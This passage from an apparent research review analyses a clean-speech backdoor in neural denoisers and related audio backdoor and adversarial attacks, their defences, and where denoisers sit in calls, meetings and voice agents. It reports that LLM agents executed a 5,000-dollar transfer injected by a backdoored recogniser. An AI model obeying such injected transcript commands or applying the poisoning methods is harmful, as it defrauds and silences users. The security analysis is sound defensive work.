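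The two figures may come from different sets of recordings. FlowSE's rate corresponds to 381 of 824 recordings, but no whole number out of 824 gives 84.15%.

It is also unclear what listeners would have heard in the failed cases. The output could have been the phrase with one word wrong, the original sentence, or an indistinct mix of the two. Any garbled output might satisfy an attacker who wants to disrupt calls, but one who wants to make a user appear to say something specific needs the exact phrase. Even a perfect result would be of little use to the second attacker, because the model learns one sentence in one synthetic voice and can't adapt it to the conversation.

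Producing the phrase is nonetheless a harder test than producing silence of what a network can learn from poisoned pairs. A mask of zeros is enough for silence, but for a phrase the network must generate speech that is absent from the input. CMGAN apparently learned to do this from mismatched pairs alone. Zhou and colleagues did not report this test for the two predictive models, and they list short phrases as future work.

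### The untested conditions

Zhou and colleagues describe the physical test as mimicking the use of a cloud speech enhancement service, but they fed recordings to their own models. They did not test a real call, meeting or cloud service, where other software may process the voice before the denoiser receives it and a codec may compress it. The experiments included neither step, and they used no speech from a noisy or echoing room or over a telephone line. When Krčo and colleagues limited their recordings to the frequencies of a telephone line, the average success rate of their speaker-triggered backdoor fell from 90.2% to 53.2%.

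The experiments also did not test live processing. The version of SEMamba that its developers compared with other denoisers processes a recording both forwards and backwards. It needs the end of the recording before it can finish the beginning, so it can't run in that form during a call. That version reached a PESQ of 3.52 before a further refinement to its training, while a forwards-only version scored 3.29 in *An Investigation of Incorporating Mamba for Speech Enhancement*. A live denoiser would have to estimate how clean the speech is from the audio received so far. Nobody has measured how long a backdoored model would take to fall silent, or whether the voice would return briefly each time a car passed.

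The most important omission is moderately clean speech, which may make up a large share of everyday speech. A simple experiment could test it by adding noise to the clean test recordings in small steps, covering SNRs from 15 to 40 dB for example, and recording the output level at each step. This would show at what SNR the backdoor activates and whether the change is abrupt. If the change is gradual, the output would be faint or broken over some range of SNRs, which users would experience as a bad connection.

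Zhou and colleagues also tested each model on the data set they had used to train it. An established check in denoising research is to train a model on one data set and test it on another, as *Speech Enhancement and Dereverberation with Diffusion-based Generative Models* does with the same two data sets, to see how the model performs with unfamiliar noise and recording conditions. Applied to the backdoor, this check would show whether clean speech from another source still triggers it and whether noisy speech from another source still passes without triggering it. The smartphone recordings partly answer the first question, but the second remains open. Zhou and colleagues name cross-dataset validation as future work.

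No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Krčo and colleagues do not mention the attack in their October review of earlier audio backdoors. Zhou and colleagues describe their procedure step by step but link to no code or trained models, so another group would have to rebuild the experiment from the description.

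## What do other attacks that use everyday sounds or voices show?

Other researchers have tested attacks related to Ouroboros in real rooms, over simulated telephone lines and on models that developers retrain before use. Most of their targets were speech recognisers, which output text or a label instead of sound, so the success rates don't carry over to denoisers. The experiments still help show what tends to weaken a trigger when it moves from a laboratory file to a user's microphone.

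### Sounds that occur on their own

Before Ouroboros, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) also left activation to chance in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, using the sounds of rain, a whistle and a bird call as triggers. They attacked small networks that sort one-second clips into ten spoken words. They mixed one of the sounds into 5% of the training clips and relabelled those clips with a word of their choice. One network then gave that word for 99.2% of test clips with rain, 99.4% with the bird call and 99.9% with the whistle. The rates for a second network, of a different design, ranged from 96.1% to almost 100%. Accuracy on ordinary clips fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

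However, Xin and colleagues apparently added the same recording of rain, from the same starting point, in both training and testing, so the networks may have learned that recording rather than rain in general. In a more realistic test, they recorded people speaking while cicadas sang, and they describe the success rate as still high.

Environmental sounds pose the same dilemma for an attacker as clean speech, because a common trigger is easily discovered and a rare one seldom activates the backdoor. But with environmental sounds, the attacker can at least choose how common the trigger is, for example by picking rain or thunder.

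Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sound*, moved from single words to whole phrases. They attacked the smallest version of Whisper and imagined it steering a voice-controlled vehicle in an industrial laboratory. Seven people recorded 100 commands each. Bartolini and colleagues attached a finger snap, a car horn, a forklift's reversing alarm or the noise of a hydraulic lift to up to 5% of the training recordings, and added a command such as "reboot" to the transcripts of those recordings. They used 8 to 12 recordings of each sound, which makes it less likely that the model learned only one specific recording.

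At a poisoning rate of 5%, the model produced the hidden command about 90% of the time when the sound came just before or after speech. The error rate on ordinary speech changed by less than half a percentage point. All the tests used audio files, so they don't show whether a real horn in a hall would have worked as well.

The hydraulic lift did much worse than the other triggers, with a success rate that barely reached 60% when it played without any speech. The training data also contained honest recordings of industrial background noise with an empty transcript, and Bartolini and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't always tell the lift from that noise. If they are right, honest examples that resemble the trigger make the attacker's rule harder to learn, which matters when the trigger is clean speech. Ouroboros removed the cleanest honest pairs from data sets that already had few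 very clean ones. A company that trains on a wider range of recordings may have thousands of honest pairs with hardly any noise, and any that the attacker fails to remove would train the model to leave clean speech unchanged.

### What a real room does to a trigger

A sound played in a room reaches the microphone along with its echoes and any background noise. Chen and colleagues rebuilt four earlier types of audio backdoor and played the triggers through a loudspeaker. An audible tone and an ultrasonic tone lost much of their effect. A specially computed sound succeeded in 35% to 98% of cases, depending on the recogniser. A burst of background noise still worked well, but that backdoor lowered two of the six recognisers' accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

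The common claim that echo breaks digital triggers is therefore too general. Echo did the most damage to triggers that depended on one exact frequency, while broadband noise largely survived. Clean speech doesn't depend on an exact sound either, but the trigger in this case is the absence of noise, so noise in the room removes it. A tone distorted by room noise can still be clear enough for the model to recognise.

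Chen and colleagues' own attack used the echo as the trigger. They didn't have to measure it in the target room, because a generative model produced artificial echoes from the room's dimensions, wall materials and the positions of the speaker and the microphone. They added these echoes to 10% of the training data, then tested recordings played from a loudspeaker 1.5 metres from the microphone in five rooms. The average success rate was between 92.9% and 98.5% for systems that recognise spoken commands and between 97.4% and 100% for systems that recognise speakers.

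The attack was less reliable when five volunteers spoke into the microphone themselves. Its average success rate was 43% to 95% for the command recognisers, depending on the model and the person, and 86% to 100% for the speaker recognisers. Some of its success with a loudspeaker may have come from the loudspeaker itself, or from recordings that resembled the training data more closely than the volunteers' speech did.

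The echo trigger was also sensitive to changes in the room. People walking about or a few extra chairs made little difference, but rearranging the desks and chairs reduced the success rate considerably. In simulated tests with rooms of similar size and materials, a backdoor made for one room worked in another in 37% to 69% of cases for commands and 42% to 92% for speakers.

Echo and noise level are both properties of the path between mouth and microphone, and both affect the whole recording. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are the best evidence so far that such a property can trigger a backdoor in real rooms with ordinary equipment. They tested microphones from three brands, and the median success rate for commands stayed above 80%. But if a tampered denoiser has learned to rely on the lack of echo in its clean training recordings, speech in a quiet room that echoes, such as a bare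 kitchen, might not trigger it.

*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) allows a direct comparison between a trigger added to a file and one played in a room. The attack targets acoustic foundation models, which are large networks that learn general features of speech from unlabelled audio. Developers then adapt them to a task such as transcription. Yun and colleagues trained a finished model further on about 115 hours of other audio, teaching it to produce useless internal values whenever a siren sounded. They then adapted it to nine tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would. The adapted models worked almost normally without the siren, but the siren reduced the accuracy of a model that identified speakers from 76.9% to 0.7%.

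For transcription, they measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. They played 204 recordings from a tablet and picked them up with a laptop one metre away. The siren came from either the same loudspeaker or a second one on the opposite side.

| Input | Word error rate, untampered model | Word error rate, backdoored model |
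|---|---|---|
| Speech, fed in digitally | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| Speech, played in the room | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| Speech and siren, fed in digitally | 13.8% | 99.9% |
| Speech and siren, one loudspeaker | 25.1% | 80.7% |
| Speech and siren, two loudspeakers | 24.8% | 82.7% |

Playing the siren in a room weakened the backdoor but didn't disable it. The error rate fell from almost 100% in the digital test to 81 or 83% in the room. The siren in the room also disturbed the untampered model, so the error due to the tampering itself fell further, from about 86 percentage points to between 56 and 58. These figures are averages over all the words, so it's unclear whether every transcript was mostly wrong or four in five were useless and the rest intact. The room test also used loud playback, at around 80 dB, and only one room.

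Yun and colleagues also varied the strength of the trigger, a siren they had mixed in at an SNR of 10 dB during tampering. The word error rate was 98.4% with the siren at that level, 93.1% at 15 dB, 53.7% at 20 dB and 11.4% without a siren. The average effect therefore faded over a range of levels, which makes a gradual change more plausible for a clean-speech backdoor too.

A trigger can also combine several sounds. In another experiment, a beep followed by a bark activated the backdoor, with a word error rate of 81.9%. Either sound alone, or the two in reverse order, did not activate it. Ordinary street noise would rarely set off such a backdoor.

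### One person's voice, and a telephone line

The speaker-triggered backdoor from Imperial College London is the most similar attack to Ouroboros, because the victim supplies the trigger by talking. Its average success rate on the medium-sized version of Whisper was 90.2% with Judi Dench's voice as the trigger. Krčo and colleagues measured average rates between 49.9% and 67.7% for four other actors with the same method. A naturally occurring trigger doesn't necessarily work equally well for everyone, and Zhou and colleagues don't break down their results by speaker.

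In some models, the backdoor also responded to voices other than its target's. Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia, wrote the attacker's phrase for 97.0% of Dench's recordings and for almost no one else. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that takes in audio directly, wrote it for 77.4% and 92.4% of her recordings, but also for 26% and 19% of the utterances in one public collection of ordinary recordings, so users would soon complain. On Whisper, the 16 voices most similar to that of the actor Naomi Watts set off her backdoor in 10.9% of cases. As with voices, there is no sharp boundary between clean and noisy speech.

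Krčo and colleagues then altered the test recordings to imitate poorer conditions. The average success rate fell to 81.4% with added noise at an SNR of 10 dB and to 83.5% with moderate echo. It fell much further, to 53.2%, when they limited the recordings to the telephone band (300 to 3,400 Hz). They simulated all three conditions rather than using a real room or telephone.

Success rates differed widely between the three training runs, which the averages don't show. For the telephone band, the standard deviation was 49.0 percentage points. Three success rates between 0 and 100% can have this mean and standard deviation only if one is close to zero, one is around 60% and one is close to 100%. The telephone band therefore almost disabled the backdoor in one model and barely affected it in another, rather than halving the effect in all three. The same calculation for the unaltered recordings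 gives one run at about 74% and two near 100%, which suggests that the weakest backdoor was also the most fragile.

Part of the voice cue evidently lies outside the telephone band. The echo trigger depended less on those frequencies. When Chen and colleagues removed everything below 500 Hz and above 3,000 Hz, it still succeeded in more than 75% of cases for commands and more than 99% for speakers. Background noise usually covers many frequencies, so a denoiser could probably tell from a narrow band whether noise is present. The loss of frequencies alone is therefore a weak reason to expect a clean-speech trigger to fail on a telephone line.

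The result for added noise, by contrast, can't support the case for Ouroboros. A trigger based on a voice survives at 10 dB because the voice is still recognisable. The Ouroboros trigger is clean speech, and speech at 10 dB is no longer clean, so a denoiser with the backdoor should process it as usual.

### When a program acts on the transcript

A lost or false transcript is a nuisance to a human reader, who may notice the error, but it can do more harm when the reader is an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software. To test this, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper to transcribe Dench's words and then append an instruction to transfer 5,000 dollars. In a simulated banking environment, they gave the transcript to an agent as the user's message.

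The instruction appeared in 93.2% of the transcripts of her recordings and in 1.7% of other people's. When it appeared, the Claude Haiku agent followed it and made the transfer in 47.9% of cases, compared with 57.3% for GPT-4o, 70.8% for Claude Sonnet and 82.3% for Claude Opus. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough overall success rate of three in four for Opus. With the smaller Qwen model as the recogniser, the instruction appeared in only 77.4% of transcripts, but GPT-4o then carried it out in 94.8% of cases.

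The agent cannot tell from the text that the added sentence didn't come from the user. The percentages will soon be out of date, since GPT-4o is a model from 2024 and newer agents may ask for confirmation before they move money. The weakness will last longer, because the agent has no access to the audio and has to trust the component that passes it the text.

A denoiser could occupy the same position, but it could do less with the rule that Zhou and colleagues tested. If it output silence, the agent would have nothing to act on. If it output a fixed phrase, that phrase could be a command, and Krčo and colleagues note that one activation may be enough for a harmful transfer. But the same command would replace whatever anyone said in clean conditions, so the fraud would be unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

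### Which defences removed the backdoors

Bartolini and colleagues countered their environmental triggers with Silero, a voice activity detector, which decides whether someone is speaking. It divided the audio into short pieces, and the system discarded those that didn't sound like speech before passing the rest to the recogniser. This almost eliminated the effect of the finger snap and the hydraulic lift. The defence worked least well against a car horn directly after speech, where the attack's success rate fell only from about 90% to 60%. The filter also removed some real speech. With the settings they consider a reasonable compromise, the word error rate rose from 1% to 4%.

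The method works because a horn isn't speech. It removes nothing from a clean-speech trigger because the detector is designed to let speech through, and clean speech is the easiest kind to detect.

Filtering the input offers little lasting protection if the attacker can anticipate the filter. Speaker anonymisation, which disguises a voice before the recogniser receives it, is another example. Krčo and colleagues found that it reduced the success rates of their Whisper backdoors to between 0% and 7.3%, but the rates were between 52.6% and 99.1% when the attacker had included disguised recordings in the training data.

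Removing parts of the network, known as pruning, didn't help much either. Yun and colleagues had to remove 60% of the neurons to lower the word error rate with a siren from 98.4% to 37.3%, and by then the rate on ordinary speech had risen from 11.4% to 23.4%. Chen and colleagues pruned their models and then retrained them briefly, but both the backdoor and normal performance stayed largely intact until almost nothing remained of the pruned layer. They conclude that the two share the same neurons. Such sharing would be unsurprising in a denoiser with a clean-speech trigger, since its normal work already depends on telling speech from noise.

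The most effective remedy was fine-tuning, or further training on new data. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on three sets of honest recordings. On Whisper, all three sets cut the attack's success rates for two target voices from 55.4% and 66.4% to 2.3% or less, even when the new data didn't include the target's voice. Fine-tuning was less reliable on the smaller Qwen model. One set without the target voices lowered the rates only from 41.8% to 19.2% and from 50.9% to 45.7%. When the new data included honest recordings of the target, the rate fell to zero for both voices.

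The siren backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning on ten hours of speech, as intended. Bringing the word error rate with a siren below 20% took at least 80 hours of transcribed speech and almost 13 times the usual training time. Yun and colleagues note that few developers would want to do this, since the reason for using a foundation model is to avoid such effort.

These results suggest that fine-tuning removes a backdoor most reliably when the new data pair the trigger with the correct output. This is difficult for a speaker backdoor because the developer doesn't know whose voice to include. For Ouroboros, the developer could easily add pairs in which clean speech is both the input and the target. A developer might do this just to stop the denoiser from damaging good recordings, which would tend to weaken the backdoor even if the developer didn't know it existed.

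### Noise that makes an honest denoiser fail

An attacker can also make an untampered denoiser turn clean speech into gibberish by adding the right noise. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked four freely available denoisers, including MP-SENet, one of the models in the Ouroboros experiments. Three failed in every condition tested, from noisy speech to speech that was practically noise-free (an SNR of 70 dB). The fourth, Full-SubNet+, was partly protected by accident, because the calculation that produces the adversarial noise became numerically unstable.

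In a listening test, 15 audio and multimedia researchers could make out almost none of the words in the attacked output of three denoisers, although the input with the added noise was still reasonably intelligible. When asked to tell attacked inputs from the originals, they were right 59% of the time, which was too close to the 50% expected from guessing to rule out chance.

The result might baffle a user in a quiet room as much as a muted call would, but the attacker has to do far more to achieve it. Calculating the noise for a recording of five or ten seconds took about an hour on a powerful graphics processor and required the model's parameters. Noise made for one denoiser had practically no effect on the other three, and it didn't even transfer between three versions of the same denoiser, Demucs. An attempt to find one inaudible noise that would work for many sentences reduced quality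 only slightly. On a live call, the attacker would therefore need to know the exact model and what the person was about to say.

Schwarzer and colleagues also simulated how sound travels through a room, partly using echoes recorded in real rooms. The same three denoisers still failed, although the noise had to be somewhat louder and caused a slight crackle. They did not simulate loudspeaker distortion, automatic volume control or codecs, any of which might weaken the carefully computed noise.

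Makarov and colleagues tried the harder task of making the denoiser output a particular sentence. They used 100 pairs of recordings, each pairing a noisy sentence from the user with a different sentence that the attacker wanted as the output. They compared a transcript of the output with the attacker's sentence, so a low word error rate meant a successful attack. At one moderate setting, the rate was 20% for a predictive model that estimates clean speech directly, 23% for one that uses a mask and 80% for a diffusion model. Attacking the diffusion model also took louder noise.

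Schwarzer and colleagues were less successful at producing chosen sentences and heard at most a faint robotic trace of the target. Different limits on the noise's loudness probably explain much of the disagreement. Schwarzer and colleagues kept the noise 12 dB below the estimated threshold of hearing, while the successful setting in the other study allowed it to exceed the threshold by up to 20 dB. When Makarov and colleagues limited the noise to the threshold, the word error rate for both predictive models rose above 100%, so the attack failed. Apparently, inaudible noise can destroy speech, but replacing the speech with a chosen sentence requires noise that a listener might notice.

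Part of the diffusion model's resistance came from the random numbers it draws while it works. With no limit on the loudness of the noise, the word error rate was 47%, and it dropped to 27% when Makarov and colleagues fixed the random numbers in advance. This resistance may not extend to backdoors. Randomness makes it harder to calculate the right input for a given model, but a backdoor is built into the model, so its attacker doesn't need that calculation. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a diffusion model, so direct evidence is missing.

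### The attacks side by side

The evidence from real conditions is thin for nearly all of these attacks, and none of the studies used a real telephone line.

| Attack | Access before deployment | Action at the time of use | Control over the victim | Evidence from real rooms or phone lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, whistle or bird call (Xin and colleagues) | 5% of the training clips and their labels | None if the sound occurs naturally | Little, unless the attacker plays the sound | Voices recorded with cicadas |
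| Horn, alarm or other workplace sound (Bartolini and colleagues) | Up to 5% of the fine-tuning data | None if the sound occurs naturally | Little, unless the attacker plays the sound | None |
| Siren (Yun and colleagues) | Retraining a public model that a developer then adopts | Playing the siren | Anyone within range of the sound | One room, 204 recordings played by loudspeaker |
| Echo of one room (Chen and colleagues) | 10% of the training data, plus a description of the room | Speaking in the room | The system in that room | Five rooms, with loudspeakers and five live speakers |
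| One person's voice (Krčo and colleagues) | Retraining the recogniser, with two minutes of the victim's speech | None | One chosen person | Simulated noise, echo and telephone band only |
| Adversarial noise that garbles speech (Schwarzer and colleagues) | No tampering, but a copy of the model's parameters | Adding noise computed for the exact sentence | One chosen recording | Simulated rooms only, partly with real recorded echoes |
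| Adversarial noise that changes the words (Makarov and colleagues) | No tampering, but a copy of the model's parameters | Adding noise computed for the exact sentence | One chosen recording and the new sentence | None |
| Clean speech (Zhou and colleagues) | 10% of the training pairs in most tests | None | None beyond the choice of product | One quiet room, 60 smartphone recordings |

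## Where do denoisers sit in calls, meetings and voice assistants?

A denoiser with a backdoor can silence only the voices that pass through it. Some products run the denoiser on the speaker's device, some on a server, and a few on the listener's device. The denoiser's location determines who can trigger the backdoor, who fails to hear the voice, and how quickly anyone finds out.

Traditional noise filters can't have such a backdoor because they don't learn from training pairs. But they cope only with steady noise such as a fan, as Microsoft (2020) explained when it added a neural denoiser to Teams, its software for calls and meetings.

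### A mobile call

The voice on a mobile call typically takes this route:

microphone → echo cancellation and noise suppression → codec → network → other phone

The phone does the first two jobs itself, and apps can use the same built-in processing. Deepgram, which makes speech recognisers, explains in its guide *Audio Preprocessing & Barge-In* how developers can turn on echo cancellation in iPhone and Android apps. It says modern phones cancel echo automatically on ordinary telephone calls.

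Echo cancellation removes the sound of the device's own loudspeaker from the microphone signal. If e is the loudspeaker sound that the microphone picks up, the signal is x = y + n + e, where y is the user's speech and n is the noise. The phone knows what it sent to the loudspeaker. It estimates how that sound changed on its way to the microphone, calls the result ê, and subtracts it:

x − ê = y + n + (e − ê)

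If the echo estimate is good, almost nothing of the other person's voice remains, so a caller can't easily set off a backdoor on someone else's phone by talking through its loudspeaker. Deepgram warns that some echo always gets through, but a backdoored denoiser that muted this remainder would do no harm. However, a recorded voice from a television or a second phone in the room reaches the denoiser along with the user's voice, because the user's phone didn't produce that sound and has nothing to subtract.

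Some phones use a neural network for their built-in noise suppression, and others don't. On iPhones, the user can select a stronger mode called Voice Isolation during a call. Calling apps can also include their own filters. Microsoft's *Add audio quality enhancements to your audio calling experience* describes filters for apps on Android, iOS and Windows, and a "deep" noise suppressor that developers can start in a web browser. Programs such as Krisp can also clean up the incoming voice on the listener's device, after it has passed through the caller's phone and a codec.

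### A video meeting

Teams runs its denoiser on the speaker's device:

microphone → echo cancellation and denoiser → codec → meeting server → listeners

The neural denoiser in Microsoft Teams was optional at first. Golestaneh's *Expanding background noise suppression across platforms and scenarios* (2022) reports that Microsoft later made it the default on Windows, Mac and iOS, when Teams had over 270 million active users. Noise suppression is still on by default, and Microsoft now offers it in the Android app too. OnMSFT's *Call quality in Microsoft Teams is getting better using artificial intelligence* reports that Microsoft chose to run it on users' devices instead of its own servers because of the cost, and that features like this one work on 90% of the devices that run Teams.

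My TechDecisions reports that Microsoft trained echo cancellation and noise suppression together as a single model for Teams, so the denoiser can't be replaced on its own. Microsoft also added a model that removes the room's echo, so that the user seems to be speaking into a nearby microphone (Microsoft, 2022). A poisoned training set could therefore affect more than noise removal.

Microsoft advises users with a high-fidelity microphone in a quiet studio to turn noise suppression off. Their speech is the most likely to be clean enough to act as a trigger, and turning suppression off would protect them from a backdoor in the denoiser. But most people with a good headset and a quiet room have probably never opened the setting.

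Zoom also applies noise suppression and echo cancellation to the microphone by default, according to Zoom's *Sound options*. The "original sound" setting turns the suppression off. According to Intel's *Zoom Uses AI to Improve Virtual Meetings*, Zoom uses deep learning to remove noise.

Google Meet can put the denoiser on the server instead:

microphone → codec → meeting server with denoiser → listeners

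Google offers this cloud version on computers and phones to customers with certain subscriptions, and an on-device version for most Android phones. Meet may switch between the two to optimise performance. If only one of them had a backdoor, a user's voice could disappear and return as Meet switched, without any change in the room, which would make the fault harder to reproduce. Noise cancellation is on by default for most business subscriptions and off for most educational ones. VentureBeat reported when the feature launched in 2020 that Google trained the denoiser by supervised learning, the general approach that Ouroboros exploits.

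Meet's noise cancellation doesn't process audio that a user shares along with their screen, so a clean recording shared this way would play normally even if the denoiser had a backdoor.

People who join a meeting by telephone have no app to process their voice, so the meeting provider has to process it after the call arrives. Microsoft's *Noise suppression for dial-in participants in Teams audio conferences* (2025) announced a machine-learning denoiser for these callers, on by default. Microsoft (2025) changed the feature's status from "Rolling out" to "Launched" on its public roadmap, but its reference page for administrators, *Set-CsTeamsMeetingPolicy*, describes the feature as not yet released. Only an administrator can turn the denoiser off, and callers and other participants have no control over it.

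Google extended noise cancellation to telephone callers in 2023 (TechRadar, *Google Meet calls will now remove background noise*). That year it also turned the feature on by default for other companies' meeting equipment that connects through the Pexip service (Google, 2023). According to Google, some customers now get "studio sound" instead, in which a model also recreates the high frequencies missing from telephone calls and many Bluetooth headsets.

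### A voice assistant or phone agent

A voice agent, such as a program that takes restaurant bookings by phone, usually runs on a server. The denoiser is often optional:

caller → network → denoiser, if enabled → voice activity detector → language model or speech recogniser

According to OpenAI's documentation, noise reduction in its Realtime API, a service for building agents that listen and talk, filters the audio before it reaches the voice activity detector and the model. It is off by default. Developers who turn it on must choose a version for close microphones, such as headsets, or one for distant microphones, such as those in laptops. OpenAI doesn't state whether the filter is a neural network.

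Voice Live, a similar service on Microsoft's Azure platform, has a filter called "deep noise suppression". According to Microsoft's *How to use the Voice Live API*, the filter works best for the person closest to the microphone. The server can also cancel echo, so that the agent doesn't respond to its own voice when the caller's microphone picks it up from a loudspeaker. Both filters are optional, but Microsoft turns them on in its sample code for connecting phone calls to the service, and developers often copy sample code.

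AssemblyAI, which makes speech recognisers, has a filter called Voice Focus that isolates the main speaker before transcription. AssemblyAI's *Isolate the caller's voice* calls the setting optional but gives the close-microphone version as the default, so a voice agent might use the filter even if its developer never set it. Developers have to request the filter for live transcription without an agent. AssemblyAI's *Voice Focus* lists two recognisers that support it and one that doesn't.

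Many recognisers don't need a denoiser. Deepgram trains its models on noisy recordings and recommends sending them unprocessed audio for transcription, because noise suppression also removes parts of the speech. It says its customers "consistently report" lower accuracy with noise suppression, but it gives no figures and has an interest in presenting its recognisers as robust. It recommends noise suppression mainly for voice agents that mistake background noise for an interruption, and considers it usually unnecessary for agents that talk to people by phone.

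A service that follows this advice has no denoiser of its own to attack, but the audio may already have passed through one in the caller's headset, phone or meeting app. A recogniser that transcribes a Teams meeting, for example, normally receives audio that the participants' devices have already processed.

Audio can also pass through two denoisers in a row. Microsoft advises developers of Voice Live agents to enable noise suppression on the user's microphone, and the server may also apply its own. In a comment on Golestaneh's announcement, a reader described a similar problem in meeting rooms, where the audio equipment may already suppress noise before Teams does.

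This order could help an attacker. If the first denoiser is normal and the second has a backdoor, the first would pass on fairly clean speech even from users in noisy places, so most users' speech might trigger the backdoor. Whether it would is unclear, since Zhou and colleagues tested only clean recordings, not speech that another denoiser had cleaned. If it did, the fault would affect so many people that it would be hard to hide.

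### Whose speech can set off the backdoor?

| Position of the denoiser | Examples | On by default? | Whose speech passes through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's device | Teams, Zoom, Meet on many Android phones | Yes in Teams and Zoom; depends on the subscription in Meet | The user and anyone else near the microphone |
| Meeting server | Meet's cloud version; telephone callers in Teams and Meet | Yes for telephone callers in Teams; depends on the subscription in Meet | Participants, including strangers who dial in |
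| Agent's server | OpenAI Realtime, Azure Voice Live, AssemblyAI | No at OpenAI; optional in Voice Live; unclear for AssemblyAI's agents | Anyone who calls the agent |
| Listener's device | Krisp | Only if the listener installs it | Everyone the listener hears |

When a denoiser runs on the speaker's device, the trigger is normally the user's own voice. Other people in the room can also supply it, since Google states that Meet doesn't remove voices from a television or people talking nearby. Zoom has an optional feature that removes these voices. According to Zoom's *Algorithm Features*, the feature uses a recording of the user's voice to separate that voice from others. An outsider would need to be in the room or control a device there to supply the trigger.

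A denoiser on a server or on the listener's device is much easier to reach, because anyone who can call can play a clean recording into it. But this gives an attacker little, because if the denoiser processes each participant separately, the backdoor would only silence the attacker's own voice or replace it with a fixed phrase the attacker could have said anyway. Both attackers and defenders can use such a call to check whether a product contains the backdoor.

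If a system mixes several voices before the denoiser, an attacker's clean speech could cause the denoiser to mute everyone on the call, but only while all the lines were quiet. Microsoft's sample code for Voice Live, for example, requests the audio of a call as one mixed stream. Whether the backdoor fires then depends largely on the noisiest line, because the noise from all the lines adds up. If the attacker's speech has an SNR of 30 dB and a listener's line adds noise 15 dB below that speech, the SNR of the mixture is only about 14.9 dB.

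### What would people notice?

On a mobile call, the other person would hear nothing and would probably say so within seconds, and both would suspect poor reception and try again. If the denoiser is built into the phone, a second call from the same quiet room would fail too, and the user may have no way to turn the denoiser off. The worst case is an emergency call, because the operator would hear only silence and the caller might not have time to find out why.

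In a meeting, the other participants would tell the speaker to unmute. The speaker can't hear the processed signal, and the operating system's input meter may still move because it can measure the sound before the meeting app processes it. People would check the headset and the mute button first. But turning off noise suppression would restore the voice at once, and a few users would discover this and report it.

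The meeting software may also show signs that a voice is being muted. Meet displays a ring that grows as the software removes more noise. If Google calculates the ring from the difference between the input and the output, a muted voice would produce a large one. Teams has indicators that, according to Microsoft, show users when and how its voice isolation feature is working. None of these displays is an alarm, and a user who has never looked at them wouldn't know how they normally look.

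The maker might take longer to realise that the fault is deliberate, because denoisers without a backdoor also mute people by mistake. In *Additional Option to -disable- background noise suppression*, a Zoom user with an elaborate set of microphones and mixers complained that the suppression sometimes muted the outgoing audio. A company could easily group the first reports of a backdoor with complaints like this. But Microsoft surveys users about quality after calls, and Golestaneh reports that the neural denoiser reduced complaints about background noise by 32%. The same survey could reveal a rise in complaints about people who couldn't be heard, if enough users were affected.

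People who phone in to Teams can't turn the denoiser off. Dialling in again wouldn't help, but joining through the app would, because their voice would then take a different route.

#### An agent that never detects speech

If the denoiser in front of a voice agent outputs silence, the agent's voice activity detector finds no speech. OpenAI's default detector detects speech by volume and ends the caller's turn after half a second of silence. If the denoiser mutes the caller throughout, the turn never begins and the agent doesn't answer. The developer can set a time limit of 5 to 30 seconds, after which the agent prompts the caller to continue, so a caller who had been talking the whole time would be asked whether they are still there.

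The first syllables might get through before the denoiser has enough audio to classify the speech as clean. By default, Voice Live's volume-based detector needs 200 milliseconds of speech to register the start of a turn, while Microsoft's more advanced detectors need 80. Speech shorter than the threshold would have no effect, but anything longer could make the agent answer a fragment of a word, which would look like poor speech recognition rather than a dead line.

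Callers would notice within a minute, but most would hang up without telling anyone. The operator of the agent would see only a few more silent calls among those from pocket dialling and bad connections. Suppose 50 of 1,000 daily calls are normally silent and the backdoor adds ten. If silent calls occur independently, their number varies by about 7 from day to day (the square root of 50), so ten more would not stand out. Over a week, the backdoor would add 70 silent calls, well above the normal variation of about 19. An operator who tracked the number of silent calls would probably notice within a week or two, but otherwise the problem might never be noticed.

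Voice Live lets developers retrieve audio that has been through noise cancellation and speech detection, and Microsoft recommends this for inspecting the processed sound. However, developers have to request the audio by message ID, and with automatic detection the server creates a message from the caller only after it detects speech. If the denoiser mutes a caller completely, there may be no message to inspect, and the developer would have to compare the call with a recording made before the denoiser.

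An attacker could use this position to disrupt a company's telephone service without flooding it with calls. The company would lose customers who call from quiet rooms with good microphones, and it might blame the language model.

#### A transcript with gaps

When transcription is on, Zoom sends live audio to a speech recogniser on its servers, and its AI assistant uses the transcript to write summaries and task lists. If a denoiser on the speaker's device outputs silence, the speaker's words are missing from all three. But the other people in the meeting also hear nothing, so they would probably fix the problem before it left a large gap in the transcript.

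A triggered backdoor is harder to notice when the denoiser processes only the recogniser's copy of the audio. A transcription tool that uses Voice Focus, for example, could filter its copy while the participants hear each other normally. Nobody in the meeting would notice a problem unless they were reading live captions. The transcript would lack everything one person said, but a summary based on it could still read smoothly. People might not discover the loss until someone looked for a decision in the notes days later, if they discovered it at all.

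This is also the one position where an attacker could benefit from silencing their own voice. Someone who knew about the backdoor could speak from a quiet room and keep their words out of the transcript while everyone in the meeting heard them. They could switch on a fan when they wanted to be transcribed. But they would need to have tampered with the tool's denoiser beforehand, and an audio recording of the meeting would still contain what they said.

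## Does speech reach the denoiser clean enough to act as a trigger?

Speech very probably reaches the denoiser clean enough to act as a trigger when someone wears a headset in a quiet room. It usually doesn't when someone talks to a smart speaker from across the room. Laptop users' speech often falls in between, at noise levels where nobody has tested the backdoor.

### Rooms and microphones

A voice gets louder as the microphone gets closer, while the noise in the room stays about the same. Ignoring echo, the voice gains 20 · log₁₀(d₁/d₂) dB when the distance shrinks from d₁ to d₂. Speech of 60 dBA at 1 metre is therefore about 70 dBA at 30 cm and 82 dBA at 8 cm, which is roughly where a headset microphone sits. Subtracting the noise in the room gives the SNR:

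| Noise in the room | Microphone at 1 m | Microphone at 30 cm | Microphone at 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dBA (very quiet room) | 30 dB | 40 dB | 52 dB |
| 40 dBA (quiet home or office) | 20 dB | 30 dB | 42 dB |
| 55 dBA (busy office) | 5 dB | 15 dB | 27 dB |

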